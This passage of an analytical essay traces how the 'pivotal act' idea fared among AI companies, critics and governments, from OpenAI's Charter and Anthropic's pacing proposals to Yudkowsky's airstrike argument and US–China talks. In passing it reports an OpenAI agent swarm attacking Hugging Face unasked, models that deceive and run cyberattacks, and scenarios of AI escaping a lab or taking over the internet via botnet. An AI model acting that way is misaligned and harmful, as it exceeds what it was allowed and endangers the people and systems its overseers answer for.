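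The Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company can believe this and also be willing to help a rival, but until a rival qualifies for that help, the company's daily work serves only the goal of staying at the cutting edge.

OpenAI later repeated the promise in weaker words in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which mentions a clause about assisting other organisations to advance safety "instead of racing with them in late-stage AGI development". In 2026 the company published new principles. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reports that they put more weight on economic benefits than the Charter had, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* says they don't mention stepping aside for another project. The omission does not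 cancel the promise, but a rival would be unwise to count on the promise.

### Leading by example at Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that some safety research needs the most capable models, so somebody who cares about safety has to build them. It also said that if nobody can make advanced AI safe, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent dangerous AI. This role is close to what Critch had recommended a year earlier, and it gives Anthropic no power over its competitors except persuasion.

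Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and lets market forces spread them. For example, he asks recruits who join because of a good practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", a phrase that almost exactly describes the first step of the pivotal act argument.

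He admits that the method works better for the leading company, because it has more power to get others to follow, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Amodei conceded only that leading accelerates the field, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and so induces others to run both races. Separately, thezvi objects that by Amodei's own account the race to the top also works from second place, though less well, so it is a weak reason for being first.

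The recruiting story suggests that practices will spread if they don't slow a company down much. A competitor that loses candidates over a missing safety report can write one with fairly little effort. It is much less likely to copy a practice that would delay its progress by several months, because it would then lose customers as well. A company that doesn't care what recruits think can ignore Anthropic's example entirely, and those who favour pivotal acts worry most about that kind of company.

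### A decisive lead for democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a decisive lead in powerful AI by securing its chip supply, scaling up quickly and denying adversaries the equipment they need. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior. It would also offer to share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries in return for their support, until its remaining adversaries found it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

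This is the closest any of the companies' writings come to the forcible use of a lead. As with a pivotal act, the holder gains an overwhelming advantage from AI and uses it to leave others no better option than to accept its terms. But Amodei does not call it a pivotal act, and reading it as one is an inference. The coalition would consist of states, the process would take years, and countries could join by consent. The purpose also differs, since a pivotal act is meant to end the acute risk period. A coalition that prevailed over every autocracy would not end that period unless it also restrained its own AI companies, any of which might build a misaligned superintelligence.

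Hanson's 2008 warning about total war also applies here, since a government that expects to lose has a reason to race harder or sabotage the coalition's AI projects.

Amodei returned to the idea several times. After the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost, he argued that chip export controls keep "democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* summarises his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In the essay, he also criticised people who had called for "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them" in 2023 and 2024.

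In a 2026 paper about competition with China, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they stopped both the evasion of export controls and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic wrote that this would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. The paper does not explain why a country that is losing would be more willing to talk, though one that sees no chance of catching up may have less to lose by agreeing to limits.

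### A pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic has also said when it would use a lead to gain time. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires safeguards as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if the safeguards were not ready, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0, from February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

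The argument for this condition resembles Yudkowsky's third step, since a careful company that stops alone does not stop the others. With a significant lead, it can stop, do the safety work and still be ahead when it resumes. The condition therefore makes sense for a single company that considers itself more careful than the rest.

If several companies adopted a policy of pausing only when they had a large lead, none of them would pause in a close race, when mistakes are most likely. The policy also gives a company a safety reason to want a bigger lead, because it can be careful only when it is ahead. Amodei has said that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they may seldom have a large enough lead to pause.

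Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In October, Amodei wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches. Around June, Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did so too. Tech Trenches calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

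### Pacing the frontier, September 2026

By September Amodei had concluded that voluntary care by one company was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

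He had not supported earlier calls for a pause because nobody could say how to use the time. He wrote that studying the alignment of 2023 models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

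Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts ongoing access like that of employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
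3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express adds that he described four levels of agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

The second step faces a legal obstacle that Critch did not discuss when he proposed spreading the work among many institutions. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the result would in effect be a cartel, because established companies can afford heavy regulation and newcomers can't. Companies may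 therefore need new legislation before they can take part in Critch's pivotal process.

Amodei wanted to slow down and stay ahead. He wrote that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him urging democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Whether both are possible depends partly on the length of the slowdown and of the lead. His November essay gives figures for the existing gaps, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

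| Lead or delay | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between US frontier companies | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei, November |
| US lead over Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei, November |
| Lead the US and its allies might lock in | 12 to 24 months | Anthropic |
| Slowdown that could greatly reduce the risk | An extra year or two | Amodei, September |

The slowdown Amodei hopes for is longer than the current American lead over China. If American companies lost a year of progress and Chinese companies kept their pace, China would catch up or move ahead. To avoid this, the United States would have to widen its lead first or persuade China to slow down too.

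Amodei's partial answer is that Chinese companies would not keep their pace. If they rely on American chips and on distilling American models, tighter controls would slow them, and so would having no stronger American models to copy. thezvi thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei allows and doubts that China would push the frontier much further alone. Nobody can measure this dependence well from outside, but it matters more to the plan than the length of the lead on any particular day.

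The New Indian Express criticises the essay's reliance on chips. It cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a two-player race. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, this ends when the laggard comes to think a catastrophe would do it more harm, not when its supply of chips falls. The newspaper counts three paragraphs about chips in the essay and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

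According to the same article, a limit on self-improvement probably could not be verified. Amodei modelled such a limit on SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators embedded in American companies could see the difference, but China would have to admit inspectors too. MIRI had proposed chip counts and surprise inspections in its draft agreement to solve the same problem.

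### How the other companies answered

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) reports that Altman named two major risks: humans losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power. The second is close to what Sutskever and Brockman feared in 2017.

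Musk, who by then ran a rival AI company, endorsed the essay too. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. The race would then continue at the same pace, and a company could build a large lead that outsiders would discover only when it chose to reveal or use it.

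Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Yudkowsky had once suggested that Hassabis might form a secret team to carry out a pivotal act. In public, at least, Hassabis has joined the other chief executives in backing coordination. His endorsement of someone else's essay and the 2022 poll of DeepMind's alignment team are weak evidence of what Google DeepMind would do with a decisive lead.

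Meta was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models. His position leaves each company to decide for itself when to delay a model.

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will not readily let companies slow down together, so the second step stalled because of the political obstacles that Wentworth and Yudkowsky had expected to defeat Critch's proposal.

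### The White House accord and the six-week delay

The government did accept a milder arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei said it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI or what it may do with a lead.

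Embedded evaluation also proved harder in practice than expected. thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for the commitment but says that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, a payment large enough to raise doubts about Accenture's independence.

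In his November essay, Amodei turned to legislation and outlined five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him saying that the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to "enshrine it in law". This is a considerable concession about the Race to the Top, since it means that setting an example will not bring everyone in.

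He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe AI could be built safely. thezvi wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The answer would show how much of his opposition comes from the race with China and how much from his confidence in alignment. MIRI's proposal removes only the race as a reason to oppose a pause.

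On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had also put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, that no incident had caused it, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, more than 100 other employees were following, and smaller experiments continued.

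If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up nearly half the lead, and Anthropic had no promise from competitors to match it. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, as a risk to investors, in the filing for its stock market listing on 26 October. But it accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

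Anthropic adopted a second limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and decides which work qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Unlike a delay by one company, such a rule would leave the order of the American companies roughly unchanged. It would still reduce their lead over China. Two such waits total four to six months, a large part of a lead of 6 to 12 months, though companies could do other work in the meantime.

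A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a statement that, according to UA.News, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. Such a ceiling would reduce the value of a lead more than a speed limit on development would. The first company to reach the ceiling would have to wait while the others caught up, so it could not turn a few months' lead into dominance. The ceiling would work only if somebody could measure how much smarter than humans a system was and stop developers in every country from exceeding the limit.

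## How journalists, critics and policy thinkers received the idea

Most people outside the forums first heard of Yudkowsky in the spring of 2023. By then he had given up hope of an aligned AI that could perform a pivotal act, and was asking governments to shut down large training runs instead. Reporters and politicians therefore argued mostly about whether AI could kill everyone and whether he was endorsing violence. They encountered the pivotal act plan, which LessWrong had debated a year earlier, mainly through his continuing belief that somebody had to stop every AI developer in the world.

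### Laughter at the White House

On 31 March 2023, days after TIME published Yudkowsky's article, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy raised it at a White House press briefing. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks…*, reports that Doocy quoted a MIRI expert's prediction that AI would kill everybody without an indefinite pause. The press secretary and several others in the room laughed. When Doocy asked whether the idea was really crazy, she said the White House had seen the institute's letter and had had a "comprehensive blueprint in place" since October.

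Her answer apparently mixed up two documents. The open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, not from MIRI. The blueprint was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers issues such as privacy and discrimination. Doocy had not mentioned airstrikes, so she did not have to give the administration's view of the article's most contentious part.

Some people took the question seriously for opposite reasons. In RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors* (2023), a journalist who covers AI worried that such dire warnings might lead governments to halt a technology that could greatly improve people's lives. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials ignore a comet heading for Earth. Yudkowsky, who told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", gained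 a much larger audience. He went on to give a TED talk and appear on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman.

Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes on data centres drew the harshest coverage. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* argued that the United States and China were most likely to bomb each other's data centres under the proposal, and that any such strike would start a war. Yudkowsky had proposed strikes on countries outside an agreement that he hoped both powers would join, so Vice was describing what would happen if one of them refused, which could easily happen.

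### Lawful and unlawful force

Critics went on accusing Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and in 2026 he replied at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He admitted that a ban on superintelligence would rest on force, as every law does. But he distinguished predictable force, which people can avoid by obeying known rules, from force that can come from anyone at any time. He wanted governments to collect specialised AI chips in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres, and to warn everyone in advance what would happen to a data centre outside the system.

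He also argued that attacks by individuals would not work. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, competitors would buy the chips that company would have bought. Halting 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Only a ban that applied everywhere would help, and no individual can impose one.

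Yudkowsky complained that opponents had invented quotations in which he called for bombing or "nuking" data centres. His article had asked governments to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He defended the plain wording by pointing to wars that began when one side misread a warning. On one historical view, for example, Hitler took Britain's polite messages about Poland in 1939 as a sign that Britain would not fight. Yudkowsky thought a treaty would be more dangerous if countries outside it did not know that its members meant to enforce it.

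His practical argument against lone attackers does not rule out a pivotal act, because an AGI that melts every GPU on Earth would meet his test of working everywhere. He had chosen the example for that reason. His other argument does rule it out, because a company that secretly prepared such machines would be using force that nobody had authorised and that its rivals could not avoid by following a published rule. By the standard of 2026, the act he described in 2021 would count as unlawful force.

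A German commenter on LessWrong had already objected to the distinction between lawful and criminal violence under the original article. The commenter wrote that someone shot by the police is no less dead than someone shot by a criminal, and that people who confuse what is legal with what is moral have taken part in terrible crimes, but respected Yudkowsky for saying openly that a treaty would have to be backed by force. Yudkowsky accepts that laws can be unjust, and claims only that people are safer when they know how to avoid violence. But a country that never signed the treaty could avoid the airstrike only by obeying a rule that others had made.

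### Reviews of the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prompted newspapers and magazines to revisit the argument. The book calls for a ban, so most reviewers asked whether superintelligence would really kill everyone and whether Yudkowsky was credible on the question. Two accounts of his career show how easily writers can leave out the pivotal act.

DT Next's *Doomsdai* says Yudkowsky has spent 20 years telling anyone who will listen that building powerful AI is a terrible idea. That is wrong for most of the period. In 2004 he was designing the goals of a benevolent superintelligence, and in 2017 MIRI still thought a minimal aligned AGI was the most likely way to end the danger. Transformer's *Book Review* is more accurate. It explains that he first tried to build AGI, then realised how dangerous it could be and turned to making it safe. But it omits that a safe AGI would also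 have had to stop everyone else from building dangerous ones.

Kraus's review for the legal and security site Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), began with MIRI's "death with dignity" announcement, and its title treats the case as unproven without dismissing it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its claim is true. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with premises they did not fully explain. The subheading of The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", weak technical analysis and bad geopolitics.

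The book's reception bears on the disagreement between Bensinger, who wanted people to speak frankly about drastic measures, and Critch, who feared that such talk would frighten others. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a similar division between MIRI and the "incrementalists", who favour moderate language, which they think keeps industry and government willing to talk. MIRI thinks the public is tired of moderate language. Each side believes that its honest opinion is also the better publicity. The book became a New York Times bestseller despite many bad reviews, which suggests that blunt writing can reach readers, but its sales don't show whether officials or AI companies became more willing to cooperate.

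### A licence for extreme measures

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement around existential risk, made the most sustained moral attack. In a 2023 Truthdig article, *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres argued that people who expect a nearly infinitely valuable future, and who judge actions by their total results, can justify almost anything that makes that future more likely. Torres borrows an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which the CIA tells the president that a lunatic in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took the arithmetic literally might conclude that he should destroy Germany.

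The example works only if the president counts people who do not yet exist. A one-in-a-million chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the roughly 84 million people in Germany. If he also counts, say, 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss rises to ten billion, and the attack appears justified. The example is a serious objection to basing policy on tiny probabilities. But Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain without a halt, so he could defend his proposal by counting only the living. Torres's comparison applies less well to him than to someone who thinks the risk is small.

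Torres also cited a social media exchange in which Yudkowsky was asked how many people could die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky answered that enough should survive to form a "viable reproductive population", so that humanity might still reach the stars. Torres took this to mean that he would let more than eight billion people die for a space-faring utopia. Yudkowsky's premise was that everyone would otherwise die, which makes his answer less bizarre than it sounds. But his mention of the stars supports Torres's point that he was thinking about humanity's future as well as the people now alive.

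Another answer is harder to reconcile with his later defence of law. Somebody asked whether he would have supported bombing the virology centre in Wuhan in 2019. He put the chance that it had caused the pandemic at roughly 50%, and said he would probably bomb it if he could do so secretly. He thought that doing it openly would lose him too much credibility on AGI. He was discussing a hypothetical trip in a time machine, but his objection to open violence here was tactical.

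Torres also reported on leaked minutes from an AI safety workshop held in Berkeley in late 2022. Somebody had suggested "be Ted Kaczynski" as a solution, and the minutes listed killing all AI researchers as a strategy. Participants noted that such proposals could harm AI governance, and Torres admitted that it was unclear how serious the proposals were. Earlier that year, Critch had asked people to joke less about attacking AI laboratories because outsiders might believe them, and the leak shows how such notes read to an outsider.

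Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies to Torres's broader attack on this family of ideas, which Torres calls TESCREAL. It argues that Torres's case for calling the movement dangerous depends mainly on its members' fondness for wild thought experiments, and that there is nothing sinister about a community trying to improve the world. This is a fair defense of philosophers who test their principles on imaginary cases, but it does not answer criticism of Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal, which he meant governments to adopt.

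### Who would hold the power

Neither of Torres's articles mentions pivotal acts, although a plan for one company to disable all the others would have illustrated the articles' argument better than a treaty does. A forum critic of the plan argued that it tries to turn a political problem into a technical one. The rule "do not build AGI" restricts people's freedom, so either most people agree to it and enforce it on the rest, or a minority imposes it with overwhelming power. A cleverer AI could make it easier for the minority to win, but would not give it any right to rule. By moving to support for an international halt, MIRI in effect concedes that the problem is political.

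In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar also attacks the halt, arguing that inspecting every data centre would require a worldwide police state. This exaggerates what chip controls would involve, since they would mostly affect the few organisations that own large clusters. His argument is closer to the truth about the research ban in MIRI's draft.

Others fear that the companies that win the race will seize power. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that even if companies learned to control superintelligence, it would obey "a tiny handful of people". The same worry applies to Soares's 2022 plan, since nobody could force the group that ended the danger to give up its power.

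### Nanotechnology and the present

The most common technical objection is that the plan relies on science fiction. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The mistake is relevant because nanotechnology was also his best-known means of melting the GPUs. It gives readers a reason to distrust his sense of how soon nanomachines could exist, though his later argument relied on a superhuman AI to design them. Shariatmadari adds that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and habitually gloomy and still be right.

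A LessWrong reader made a more specific criticism, that the example of melting GPUs assumes an AI could design the necessary machines by thinking about chemistry and engineering alone. If the technology that would actually work required the AI to understand human minds, MIRI could not make the AI safer by keeping it ignorant of them. Yudkowsky had granted that the example was unrealistic, but the same question arises for any replacement.

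Torres made a more fundamental objection in October 2025, arguing in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that no one could keep a superintelligence under control for long. Torres cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. If a system keeps rewriting itself, its makers would need a guarantee that every new version was as safe as the last. This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's original Friendly AI, which was supposed to look after the world indefinitely. It is weaker against a task AGI that does one job and then stops, because its makers would need it to stay safe only until then.

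Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and also wants to stop its development. But Torres wants the halt to be permanent, and accuses them of hiding from their readers that they want humanity to build superintelligence eventually and expect technologically altered successors to replace ordinary humans. MIRI had published its support for eventually building superintelligence in its 2024 strategy update, though readers of the book might miss this. On successors, Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice humanity for wiser and happier ones if that were the only reliable way to get them. Yudkowsky added that people did not face this choice. People who would support a halt to protect the human species may therefore disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what should follow it.

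Torres would rather spend the money going into the AI race on ecosystems, poverty and health care, and cites an estimate that the race would cost about $1.5 trillion in 2025. Another reviewer complained that the book hardly mentions climate change. Critics of AI safety often say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but the money Torres wants to redirect is what companies spend on the race, which MIRI also wants to stop. Torres's objection is stronger against the old plan, under which the careful project itself would have had to build an AGI.

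### From one laboratory to one country

Policy writers applied the idea of a decisive lead to governments. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027. He expected automated AI researchers to speed up progress so much that superintelligence would soon follow, giving whichever country had it a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to build it first, through a government-led project with security tight enough to keep China from stealing the technology.

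Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would improve safety, because a project one or two years ahead could spend months on alignment and stay in front, while one only a month or two ahead could not. Once ahead, the United States and its allies could offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted limits on dangerous uses. This resembles a pivotal act in that the first holder of superintelligence ends the race on its own terms. But Aschenbrenner had an elected government in mind as the actor and a dictatorship with superintelligence as the main enemy, and he was much more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people would manage to align superintelligence.

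In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, responded to this kind of plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that China would have a reason to stop an American project to build superintelligence before it finished. If the project succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, China might perish along with everyone else. China could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. The United States could respond to a Chinese project in the same way, for the same reasons. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

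Aschenbrenner writes about a decisive advantage and Hendrycks and his co-authors about a strategic monopoly, but neither work frames its argument as one about pivotal acts. Hendrycks and his co-authors apply Hanson's and Critch's worry to states, but they expect fear of sabotage to restrain a bid for dominance as well as to provoke an attack. They rely on the threat of destruction to keep the peace, whereas Critch wanted companies to stop planning to destroy one another's hardware.

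Deterrence of this kind works only if a rival can detect the bid in time and stop it. A better algorithm running in an old data centre might go unnoticed. Governments would also have to agree, at least roughly, on what counts as a bid. If they don't, one might bomb a training run that was never meant to produce superintelligence, or wait until an attack would achieve nothing.

Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes an essay he published in November 2026, in which he said it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. He thought the industry would have to leave its "default path" to avoid handing society over to AI.

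### What legislators and officials took up

Wang's essay prompted some politicians to call for measures similar to MIRI's. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and could not wait until 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. They spoke of bans and regulation, and neither mentioned pivotal acts.

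Yudkowsky describes one case in which he may have directly influenced a proposal. Supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a provision to stop GPU exports to countries without similar rules. He wrote that he was amazed his words might have had any effect. The provision reflects his old premise that stopping only some developers does not help, but it would still leave other countries free to use the chips they had or make their own.

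The Trump administration accepted a different part of the reasoning. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and said in the same remarks that "whoever wins SI wins". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general, so officials who use it may mean today's chatbots or drones. Even so, Trump's remark assumes that the first country to succeed will dominate. Yudkowsky also thought the first AGI would be decisive, but he wanted its owner to use it to end the race.

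### The dialogue with China

The United States and China announced a new dialogue on AI in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. The two governments agreed to discuss risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

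Before travelling to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he wanted them to share methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

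Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a broader account, saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations".

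By December, the two governments had a forum, a plan for an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. They had not announced limits on training, inspections or a count of chips, the measures MIRI's draft agreement depends on. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the understanding would not affect competition for AI supremacy. He thought American laboratories had to stay ahead because they were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

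An incident channel could still matter a great deal in the situation Hendrycks and his co-authors described. If an AI escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating it as an act of war. The understanding about military decisions would do less to prevent a deliberate bid for dominance, because a president could order an AI to disable every rival's data centres and still keep a human in command.
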